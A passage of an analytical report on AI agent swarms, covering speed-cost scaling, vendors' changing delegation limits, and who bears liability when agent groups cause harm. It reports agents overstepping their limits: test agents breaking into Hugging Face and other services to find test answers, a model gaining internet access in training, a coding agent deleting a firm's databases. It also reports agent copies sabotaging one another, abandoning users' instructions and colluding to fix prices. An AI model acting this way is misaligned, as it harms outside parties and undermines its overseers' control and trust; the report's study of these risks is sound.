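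OpenAI used an unreleased model with no public price. At Fable 5.2's rate, the output alone would cost $5.2 million, about five times the $1 million prize for solving the problem. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he "wouldn’t even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and explained that OpenAI had trained a very powerful model, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't checked because runs of that size are so expensive. Brown has reason to promote his own field, which makes his assessment somewhat more credible.

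Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 had similar results. The model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and that further gains were much smaller. When the teams had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

If that holds generally, large swarms mostly save time, and a firm willing to wait can keep to a small team or even a single agent. A 17 September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, is evidence against this. Teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. A team also completed one task that the single agent never finished. The teams' advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents can check their progress.

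Lin's account of Cursor's swarm suggests why. A single agent on a long job has to remember both the overall plan and the details of the current piece, and its context window fills up. In a swarm, the planner never sees the details, and each worker sees little beyond the details of its own piece. Lin suspects that this separation explains the swarm's success better than working in parallel does. If Lin is right, even a firm that doesn't mind waiting would lose something by forbidding all delegation. But it could get much of the benefit from a constrained design, in which one planner delegates to a layer of workers that may not delegate further.

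### How much speed costs

Economists usually measure how well workers can share a job using a number called λ, which Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has applied to swarms. A group of n workers finishes a job n^λ times as fast as one worker. Ten workers are therefore ten times as fast as one when λ is 1, and no faster when λ is 0. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it falls as workers get in each other's way.

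If every agent costs the same per hour, using n agents multiplies the cost of the job by n^(1−λ), which is n divided by the gain in speed, n^λ. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.2 times faster, 3.2 times the cost | 4 times faster, 2.5 times the cost | 5 times faster, 2 times the cost |
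| 100 | 10 times faster, 10 times the cost | 16 times faster, 6.3 times the cost | 25 times faster, 4 times the cost |
| 1,000 | 32 times faster, 32 times the cost | 63 times faster, 16 times the cost | 126 times faster, 8 times the cost |

If λ was 0.6 for the Navier–Stokes run, a single agent would have needed about two and a half years. This fits Brown's view that the result was mainly due to the model's ability, and that the swarm made it faster. A thousand agents would have needed about 15 days and 40% of the tokens the run used. At the price above, OpenAI would have paid roughly $3 million extra to finish 11 days sooner.

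The same formula shows that the two Fermat runs differed in more than size. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times larger, and at λ = 0.6 it should have been 6 times faster and used 3.3 times as many tokens. It was 9 times faster and used a third as many tokens, a tenth of the predicted number. The better model and the material from the first run probably explain most of that difference, although better coordination may also have raised λ.

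The formula overestimates what a swarm can achieve on jobs where some steps have to wait for others. If 5% of a job must happen in order, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times faster than one agent could. λ also depends on the task. In the Minecraft planning tests by Kim and colleagues, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

### Where speed would force a firm's hand

For separate, routine jobs like the insurer's 4,000 storm claims, a fixed workflow is already about as fast as a swarm. The claims don't depend on each other, so the insurer's code can run the five steps on all of them at once. Speeding up a single claim wouldn't help much, because the customer is usually waiting for a roofer or for the employee who approves the letter.

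When the parts of a large job depend on each other, however, each further hour saved costs more than the last. If one agent would take 100 hours and cost $1,000, then at λ = 0.6 ten agents would take 25 hours and cost $2,500, so each hour saved costs $20. Going from ten agents to a thousand cuts the time to about 1.6 hours but raises the cost to about $15,800, so each further hour saved costs almost $570. A firm preparing its case over the collapsed warehouse might be willing to pay for ten agents, but with months until the hearing, it has no reason to pay for a thousand.

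Firms will pay far more when the first to finish takes everything. Suppose two companies compete for a $100,000 prize by doing this job. With one agent each, they win equally often, and each expects to make $49,000. If one switches to ten agents, it spends $1,500 more and nearly always wins, so the other has to follow. Each can keep adding agents until it spends the $50,000 it can expect to win, at about 17,700 agents. They would still win equally often, but together they would have spent the value of the prize on tokens. A company that limited itself to ten agents would almost never win, however well it ran them.

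Few markets are this extreme, but computer security comes close. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it before the defender repairs it, and attackers won't respect a limit on agents. Help Net Security quotes a security executive who welcomes public access to Fable 5 because it lets defenders work at the attackers' speed. A defender that keeps a slow design because its records are easier to audit could lose far more in a break-in than it saves on audits.

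Research is another such market when priority matters. International Business Times reports that OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. It learned only after finishing that their result concerned different equations. But coming second often still has value. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. His project is building a library for people to read and reuse, and the agents' 13 million lines don't replace it.

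The pressure is probably greatest in AI development, because a swarm that runs experiments faster can help its developer finish a better model sooner, and that model can then run the next experiments. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold gain. A developer that refused a threefold gain could soon fall a model generation behind. The companies with the strongest reason to use loosely organised swarms therefore also sell agents to everyone else and set the default limits on those agents.

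## Whether vendors and firms have kept their limits on delegation

Anthropic, OpenAI and the open-source project OpenClaw all loosened their limits on delegation during 2026. Anthropic also tightened its limits several times that year. None of the three attributed any change to a rival's move.

### Claude Code's changing limits

Until June, Claude Code's main agent could start subagents, but those subagents could not start their own. By then this ban did little to limit the number of subagents. Anthropic had introduced dynamic workflows in late May, according to its *What's new* (2026), so a script could already run hundreds of subagents on a single layer. Anthropic ended the ban on 10 June, according to its release note *v2.1.172*. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* points out that the official documentation still gave the old rule in three places.

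The table lists the main changes from then on. Most entries come from Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code. The one for 19 July comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five levels deep | Looser | None for the change itself |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents | Tighter | To stop "runaway delegation loops" |
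| 19 July | Instructions tell Claude not to start subagents unless the user asks | Tighter | To keep small jobs cheap |
| 21 July | Nesting is off by default, and at most 20 subagents run at once | Tighter | To stop one message from starting an unlimited number |
| 24 July | Nesting is on again, up to three levels deep | Looser | None |
| 7 August | The cap of 200 per session goes | Looser | Long sessions no longer refuse new subagents |
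| 11 September | Customers can let a workflow run up to 256 agents at once | Looser | For large jobs limited by the speed of the model |
| 14 September | The guideline for a medium workflow falls from 15 agents to 10, and Pro plans default to small ones | Tighter | None |

Anthropic explained only one part of the June change, the cap of five levels, which was meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". The July changes look like a reaction to agents that delegated too much. On 7 July Anthropic made subagents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent, a handoff that uses tokens without getting work done. In the instructions of 19 July, it told Claude not to treat a request to be "thorough" as a reason to start several agents.

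Nesting was off by default for only three days. As of late November, the default still allowed three levels of nesting and 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Removing the old cap of 200 per session greatly increased the number of subagents a long job could start. If each subagent takes six minutes, a session running 20 at a time would have reached the cap in an hour. Without the cap, it could start 4,800 in a day.

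Anthropic also made a similar change to a limit unrelated to delegation. On 17 July it capped web searches at 200 per session. In October it replaced that cap for interactive sessions with an allowance that refills at 100 searches an hour. This suggests that fixed totals work poorly for sessions that run for many hours, whatever competitors are doing.

The release that removed the cap on subagents also let separate Claude Code sessions send each other messages. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) gives the example of one session telling another about a renamed database field. Such messaging matters for the other half of a delegation ban, the rule against handing work to existing agents. A session in Anthropic's desktop app can send only a limited number of messages to a user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type. On 9 November, Anthropic doubled that limit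 from 10 to 20.

### OpenClaw and Codex

OpenClaw loosened its limits more than Anthropic did. In February, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, users could allow one to five levels of delegation, the default was one, and the project recommended two for most purposes. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the range was the same but the default had risen to five.

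In February, the default limit of eight running subagents applied to the whole system. By October, in a less visible change, it applied separately to each agent that starts others, so the new depth allowed more subagents to run at once.

| OpenClaw's defaults | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of subagents | 1 | 5 |
| Active children per agent | 5 | 5 |
| Limit of eight running subagents | Shared by all agents | Separate for each agent that starts others |
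| Most subagents active at once | 5 | 3,905 |

The last figure is the sum 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125. Few users will get near it, because most would find it too expensive or too slow. But in February, a user who raised the depth to five could have had only eight subagents running at once unless they also changed a second setting.

OpenClaw's developers originally added nesting controls partly to "reduce subagent token waste", according to a note on the change in a copy of *Sub-Agents*. The October documentation doesn't explain the higher default, but it does describe controls on what subagents can do and what information they can access. For example, a subagent keeps the permissions that applied to whoever requested it, and one that starts under a different agent can use the owner's private memory only if the owner asked for it in a direct chat.

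OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, originally had a fixed limit on how many levels of subagents it could create. A code change, *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, turned the limit into a setting. According to OpenAI's documentation in June, the defaults were one level of subagents and six open agent threads, and Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked. OpenAI advised most users to keep the default depth because deeper nesting could lead to repeated delegation, which uses more tokens, takes longer, puts more load on the user's computer and is less predictable.

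Later that month, Codex gained a setting for how readily it delegates. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a "proactive" mode, in which Codex decides when to use subagents. Vaughan suggests combining it with a budget of 50,000 tokens for exploratory work. When the budget runs out, the main agent can use only what its subagents have finished. At Fable 5.2's output price, that many tokens would cost at most $2. A budget like this controls spending without limiting how the agents divide the work.

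In July, OpenAI's Codex began to require a new multi-agent system for the models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, according to *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026). The system encrypts the instructions that agents give their subagents, so customers who want readable records of delegation have to take extra steps to get them.

### Whether competition caused the changes

The makers' stated reasons are nearly all about cost, speed, computing resources and predictability. It is hard to find a safety reason for any of the limits on the depth of delegation or the number of agents, unless "runaway" also covers harm to other people. The context suggests that it mostly means waste.

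Anthropic's safety changes to delegation in the same months dealt with what agents tell each other and what they are allowed to do. In July, it strengthened Claude Code against malicious instructions hidden in material that a subagent reads. In August, it began checking messages to other sessions before they are sent, but only in the mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user. In September, it added a similar check on what subagents report back. These checks would probably protect an insurer from a harmful instruction spreading between agents better than a limit of three levels would.

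The history is weaker evidence for the competition view than it first appears, because that view predicts that firms will drop limits that protect other people, and the limits in these products mainly protect the customer from a large bill or a slow computer. If a customer would rather pay the bill than be unable to start new subagents, removing the cap may simply be good service. The history has no clear case of a vendor considering whether to keep a limit that protects people like the insurer's policyholders.

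Still, competition may have contributed. On 16 March, Willison (2026) listed seven coding products that supported subagents, so customers already had alternatives. OpenClaw offered nesting about four months before Claude Code did. Companies rarely announce that they are copying a rival, so the lack of any mention of competition in the changelogs is only weak evidence that it played no part.

OpenAI added its proactive mode in June, but Anthropic tightened its limits in July, which doesn't fit a simple race to loosen limits. A vendor that feared losing customers to less restricted products would be unlikely to tighten its limits, unless it was losing even more customers because of runaway agents. Competition can favour tighter limits too, because people may leave a product that uses up their allowance on pointless subagents.

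Anthropic may also have restored nesting because its models improved. It did so in the release that introduced Claude Opus 5, and a model that delegates more sensibly needs fewer restrictions. But releases often bundle unrelated changes, so the shared date is only weak evidence. Another possible reason is that turning nesting off broke too many customers' projects. Anthropic is more likely to have learned this from complaints than from lost customers, because three days is too short for many customers to leave.

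How customers pay also affects a vendor's incentive to limit subagents. Each extra subagent brings in revenue when customers pay by the token, but under a flat subscription it costs the vendor money and uses up the customer's allowance. This fits Anthropic's decision to make small workflows the default on Pro subscriptions. But token revenue can't explain why OpenClaw loosened its limits, because its users pay the model provider they choose, not OpenClaw.

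### Defaults and bans

Most of the limits in this history are defaults, which a customer can change with one setting. Anthropic turned nesting off by default in July, and the next day *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) explained how to turn it back on with a single line. Such a default restricts only customers who want the limit or never look at the setting.

Many firms may have little reason to exceed a default limit, so defaults can still affect how much delegation goes on. But the firms under the most competitive pressure to exceed the limit will change it. Suppose 1,000 firms use a product that allows one level of subagents by default, and 50 of them would earn much more with three levels. Those 50 would change the setting, whereas a ban would hold them back. The default would limit only the other 950, which had little reason to exceed it.

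| Kind of limit | Example | Who can exceed or remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to the model | Claude Code's guideline on workflow size | The model, without anyone's permission |
| Default | Claude Code's three levels | A user, with one setting |
| Vendor's ceiling | OpenClaw's maximum of five levels | The vendor, or a user who edits the open-source code |
| Firm's own ban | A company-wide rule that denies the tool for starting subagents | The firm's administrators |

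When Claude reaches a cap on subagents, it either does the work itself or asks the user to raise the cap, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026). This is convenient for a programmer in a hurry, but in a firm that relies on the cap as a safeguard, it lets an employee remove that safeguard by agreeing to the request.

Claude Code's default limit of 20 subagents at once also has exceptions. In the current version, Anthropic doesn't enforce it when a user has turned on a setting called ultracode. Agents in dynamic workflows have separate limits. Resuming a finished subagent doesn't trigger a check of the limit either, so the number running can rise above 20. A firm that wanted no more than 20 agents running at once would have to control the use of ultracode, dynamic workflows and resumed subagents.

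A firm that relies on a vendor's default lets the vendor change the firm's policy. Suppose the insurer had used Claude Code in May to sort its storm claims and had told its auditors that no subagent could start another. The update of 10 June would have made that statement false without anyone at the insurer making a decision. If the insurer had written its own rule denying the tool for starting subagents, the statement would have stayed true.

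Even a customer's own ban may cover less than it appears to. Claude Code has a setting that turns off dynamic workflows. On 29 September, Anthropic changed two code-review features so that they run despite this setting, unless an administrator has imposed it on the machine that does the review. An individual user's ban therefore stopped covering those reviews. In October, Anthropic gave administrators a way to turn an organisation's settings into upper limits. Firms that want binding limits can therefore have them, and vendors keep improving the tools for this even as they loosen the defaults.

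Competition pushes vendors to loosen limits for customers who want more freedom, but vendors can still offer strict settings to everyone else. An insurer can therefore keep its ban on delegation even though Anthropic now allows three levels of delegation by default. Competition would end the ban only if the insurer's own managers decided that it cost too much, and vendors' changelogs don't record how often firms make that decision.

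### How firms build the agents they deploy

Most of this history also concerns tools for programmers, who can watch agents work and test the result. A system that answers customers or settles claims has less room for mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production*, from December 2025, is the best evidence on such systems. It combines 20 case studies with a survey of 306 practitioners and covers 26 fields.

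The deployed agents had little independence. In 68% of cases, an agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty, which supports the builders' view that firms restrict agents because the agents work better that way.

An agent that stops for a person after ten steps may still choose all ten itself, so the 68% figure is evidence of close supervision but only weak evidence of fixed workflows. The better evidence for fixed workflows is that 16 of the 20 case studies used them. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, even if the researchers had picked the systems at random. They also relied on teams willing to discuss their work, who may be more careful than average.

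The survey is a year old and describes only one moment. Hints of what has happened since are mixed. Companies were still proposing fixed pipelines to Anthropic in October 2026, while some brokers had already connected agents to live client accounts. Firms may be keeping fixed workflows for their established processes while trying freer agents on new ones. In that case, the share of systems with fixed workflows could fall without any firm giving one up.

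Repeating the survey would show whether this is happening, if it covered the same firms. An insurer that used a fixed workflow in 2025 and a free agent for the same job in 2026 would have dropped a limit, but one that kept the workflow and added an agent for warehouse disputes would not. A survey of different firms might not distinguish these two cases.

The repeat would also need more systems. Researchers drawing a new sample would need about 80 systems in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of fixed workflows from 80% to 60%. With 20 in each round, they would probably miss a fall unless it took the share below 40%. They should also ask why each firm changed its design, because a firm dropping its workflow after losing customers to a faster rival is much better evidence of competitive pressure than a firm dropping it because a new model made fewer mistakes.

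### What vendors could count

Vendors could answer part of the question much sooner from their own usage data, by counting how many customers raise a limit above the default, how many lower it, and how many ban delegation altogether. If nearly every firm with a ban kept it while its competitors delegated freely, that would be strong evidence against the competition view. Evidence that firms tended to lift their bans soon after others in their industry did would support it.

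The three days in July when nesting was off by default were a small natural experiment. Anthropic could measure what share of the customers who had been using nested subagents turned them back on. A high share would mean that customers quickly lift a limit that gets in their way. A low share would be harder to interpret, since some customers wouldn't have installed the update or noticed the change before Anthropic reversed it.

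For a second test, Anthropic could compare the share of sessions that reached the cap of 200 subagents before 7 August with the share that went past 200 afterwards. Removing the cap was a minor convenience if only one session in 10,000 did either. But if one in 20 did, the cap had been limiting a lot of work, and the affected customers would have had a good reason to look for a product without one.

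These counts would be incomplete because customers can turn off the reporting that sends usage data to Anthropic. Firms careful enough to ban delegation are probably also more likely to turn off reporting, so the counts would tend to miss firms that have kept their limits.

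## Who pays when a group of agents causes harm

The competition view assumes that a firm that drops a limit pays for little of the resulting harm. The worked example used an invented figure of 10% for the firm's share. The real share depends on what kinds of harm groups of agents cause, and on whether courts, contracts and insurers make the firm pay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents that were supposed to work separately divided up the work and broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hundreds of agents took part, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this improved their scores.

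OpenAI had not given these agents any tools for working together, so they were already under something like a delegation ban. The company believes they carried over habits from other training, in which agents do work in groups. A firm that forbids delegation may therefore still be using a model that has learned to cooperate. But ordinary safeguards seem to help. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell when it ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

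By OpenAI's account, the agents caused an outage in its research systems and gained full control of one research cluster. Outside the company, they reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that the cloud company Modal Labs had found an OpenAI agent in its systems. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service.

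OpenAI had the largest known bill. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. Experts valued that at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million, though OpenAI may have drawn the chip time from its existing research budget. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and review more than 17,000 actions by the agents, but it decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing power for security research. According to the technology site TechSpot, OpenAI did not publicly agree to either request at the time, although it helped with the investigation.

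If the outside victims spent $1 million and OpenAI spent $7 million, OpenAI bore seven-eighths of the total, far more than the 10% in the worked example. But OpenAI's spending compensated nobody, and no court ordered it. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect their price. An insurer whose agents underpaid several hundred customers would face no such pressure unless somebody noticed. Even OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story in The Business Times.

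In response, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August and expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic, a close rival, said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

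On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, a halt that the Chinese site IT之家 also describes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out the current rules. Frontier models train without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also keep testing whether agents can contact other agents they should be isolated from. These rules limit agents' access and increase monitoring, but OpenAI still trains and sells agents that work in groups.

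### Harms that come from interaction

Anthropic produced three other kinds of harm in its August experiments. In the first, it gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other out and shutting down each other's work. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force. Most of the 120 runs with each of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

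The newsletter One Useful Thing argues that agents are easier to organise than people partly because they don't protect their turf. These agents had no turf, but they still fought when their orders conflicted. A truce also leaves somebody worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the three languages, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

In the second experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

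In the third experiment, a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. Competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

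| Harm | What the deploying firm bears | What other people bear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firm's own agents sabotage one another | Lost work, tokens and staff time | Delays, if a service stops |
| Two firms' agents sabotage one another | Its own lost work | The other firm's lost work |
| Agents flood a shared queue | Delays to its own jobs | Delays to everyone else's jobs |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Nothing, since it earns more | Higher prices for buyers |
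| Agents break into another company | Investigation, delay and lost trust, if someone traces the attack | The victim's costs |
| The insurer's agents adopt an unfair rule | The complaints that succeed | Losses to customers who never complain |

A firm has good reason to prevent the first kind of harm without any law, but it can bear only a small share of the other kinds. If ten firms use a queue equally and one firm's agents jam it, that firm suffers about a tenth of the delay. With price-fixing, the firm profits from the harm. Competition law can punish an agreement to fix prices, but it generally allows a seller to match a rival's public prices independently, so a firm whose agents only read public prices might pay nothing.

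A ban on delegation would prevent few of these harms, because the conflicting agents got their instructions from people, and prices can stay high even when each seller has only one agent. A fixed workflow would do more against sabotage, because none of the insurer's five steps lets a model shut down another program. But a fixed step that copies the lowest price on a public list could keep prices high just as an agent without a fixed workflow could. A remedy for one harm can also enable another. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on how to use a queue, but sellers' agents could use a forum to agree on prices.

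### Negligence and contracts

A victim who has no contract with the firm usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), by lawyers at Foley Hoag, treats liability for the Hugging Face break-in as an open question. One difficulty is deciding what reasonable care requires when agents organise themselves. Courts often look at what similar firms do. An insurer that switches to a swarm may look careless while most insurers use fixed workflows, but the same decision looks normal once most of them have switched. Competition can therefore lower the standard that negligence law enforces.

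The insurer's own customers have an easier case. The insurer owes them the payment promised in their policies, whether a clerk or a group of agents made the mistake. But an underpaid customer has to notice the mistake and ask for the rest. If one in ten does so and receives the full amount, the insurer bears 10% of the harm. Group claims could raise that share. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that every EU country must now have a procedure for consumers to sue together.

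Contracts can also move the cost away from the firm. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Large business customers might negotiate better terms, but few individuals could.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. A claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. A company that sells another company's agent under its own brand can also be liable.

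The directive also lets courts order a defendant to disclose its records, and lets them presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). This could matter a lot in a case about a swarm, because the firm has the logs and the victim doesn't.

But the directive covers very little of the harm in the table. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. An underpaid policyholder couldn't claim either, because the loss is purely financial. A person could claim if their house burned down because a defective agent mismanaged the heating.

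Harm during testing is another gap, since the main model in the July break-in was never on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a separate AI liability law after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal. The parties in the European Parliament are divided over such a law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

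An EU directive generally binds companies only once each country has put it into national law. In October, Germany was well advanced in doing this and Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December. Italy already has a separate decree for people harmed by AI systems, in force since 30 September. Courts may presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims may claim directly from the firm's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Britain is still consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

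### What insurance does to the incentive

Liability insurance provides money to pay victims, but it can also weaken a firm's reason to be careful. Suppose a court makes the imaginary insurer pay $10,000 for every serious failure, and the insurer's own liability policy covers all but the first $1,000 of each payment. If its premium is the same whether it uses a fixed workflow or a swarm, the insurer again bears only 10% of the extra harm from switching to the swarm.

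If liability premiums depended on the design, the firm would have a stronger reason to keep the limit. In the worked example, the swarm causes 80 extra serious failures across 400,000 claims a year. These cost $800,000, of which the firm pays $80,000 and its liability insurer pays $720,000. After model prices halve, the swarm earns the firm an extra $400,000 a year before any harm. If premiums are the same for both designs, the firm gains $320,000 a year by dropping the limit. If its liability insurer charged $720,000 more for the swarm, the firm would keep the limit, because dropping it would lose $400,000 a year.

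No insurer appears to have published a premium that depends on whether agents may delegate or choose their own steps. The closest evidence is in Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, which reports that some insurers have begun to distinguish between supervised and fully autonomous AI. It suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each system and what the firm forbids its agents to do. Firms with poor answers may face higher premiums or narrower cover, but the article gives no figures. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that premiums will increasingly depend on permissions, human approval, monitoring and audit trails. A well-controlled swarm could meet all these conditions.

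Insurers also lack the data to set such a premium. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers have few past claims to learn from, and that the break-ins by AI developers' agents caused no reported damage.

Some insurers are excluding AI instead. In January 2026, the body that drafts much of the standard wording for US policies released exclusions for generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The main exclusion removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI. This makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, which should make it more careful. But an exclusion this broad also applies to models inside a fixed workflow, so it doesn't reward a firm for keeping a limit on its agents.

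An exclusion can make a firm more careful only if the firm also knows about it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports this warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company benefits from the concern because it sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. A firm that wrongly thinks it has cover is no more careful than an insured one, and it may be unable to pay its victims.

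In cyber insurance, by contrast, leading insurers are adding explicit cover for AI. But cyber policies can become less likely to pay as agents gain freedom. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's databases in nine seconds, using access it already had. Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, and there was none in this case. This gap in cover is the closest thing to a current price on autonomy, but a firm may discover it only after a loss.

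According to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), if one company's agents attack another company, the victim's cyber insurance may pay, but it is doubtful that the agents' owner is covered. If the victim's insurer doesn't recover the money from the owner, everyone who buys cyber insurance shares the cost.

### How large the firm's share would have to be

The earlier condition for keeping a limit gives the share of the harm a firm would have to bear. In the worked example, the swarm adds $2.00 of expected harm per task, and each extra percentage point of success is worth 20 cents. Each extra point therefore raises that share by ten percentage points.

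| Swarm's extra successes | Starting model prices | Prices halve | Prices fall to a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percentage points | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10 percentage points | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 15 percentage points | 50% | 100% | 125% |
| 20 percentage points | 100% | 150% | 175% |

Where the table shows more than 100%, the firm would drop the limit even if it had to compensate every victim in full. Only a fine, or damages larger than the victims' losses, would stop it. But if $10,000 is a fair measure of the harm from each failure, the swarm's benefits in these cases would exceed its total harm, so keeping the limit would make society worse off.

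It is hard to make a firm bear 50% of the losses through lawsuits. If half of all victims notice the harm, half of those make a claim and half of the claims succeed, the firm bears 12.5%. To raise that to 50%, each fraction would have to be about 79%, or courts would have to award successful claimants four times their losses.

A smaller share of the harm might be enough to make the firm monitor its swarm. If monitoring adds 20% to costs, as at OpenAI, it costs 25 cents a task once model prices have halved. Suppose it prevents half of the extra serious failures, which saves $1.00 in expected harm per task. A firm that bears 10% of the harm saves only 10 cents, so it won't buy monitoring unless its share rises above 25%. The monitored swarm remains more profitable than the fixed workflow until the firm's share passes 75%. Stronger liability is therefore likely to lead firms to monitor their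 swarms well before it leads them to keep fixed workflows.

### Losses that a firm cannot pay

Liability is weakest against rare disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Imagine a firm worth $50 million that limits its swarm of agents. Dropping the limit would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but bankruptcy caps the firm's own expected loss at $50,000. If dropping the limit earns the firm an extra $400,000 a year, it will do so, though it wouldn't if it faced the full $1 million. Raising the damages wouldn't change this, because the firm can't pay more than $50 million, or 5% of the harm. This is one reason some people want rules that apply before any harm occurs.

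Governments could require such firms to buy insurance, as they do with drivers. An insurer can pay more than most firms, and it would charge for the risk in advance. But insurers are wary of many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Linked claims are more likely because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, as Anthropic found. Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers, so firms may be unable to insure against the losses they are least able to pay themselves.

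### A court ruling or a premium

A court could settle part of the question by deciding whether it is negligent to let agents organise themselves without a limit on delegation or a fixed order of steps. The break-in at Hugging Face might have led to such a ruling, but the company chose not to sue. Firms may also take such disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions are usually confidential and don't bind courts. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, from the arbitration company JAMS, already describes harm between AI systems as a new category of dispute.

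Insurers could provide an answer sooner. Suppose serious failures occur in 1 of every 10,000 tasks with a fixed workflow and 3 of every 10,000 with a swarm. An insurer would need records of about 80,000 tasks under each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm that handles 400,000 claims a year could produce both sets of records in about five months.

In the worked example, the limit would survive a halving of model prices only if the extra premium and any losses the firm still pays itself came to at least $1.00 a claim. A smaller difference would show that insurers think the design matters, but firms would still have reason to switch. Equal premiums would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that swarms cause no extra harm or that their victims rarely get paid.

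## Whether the work of a swarm can be audited

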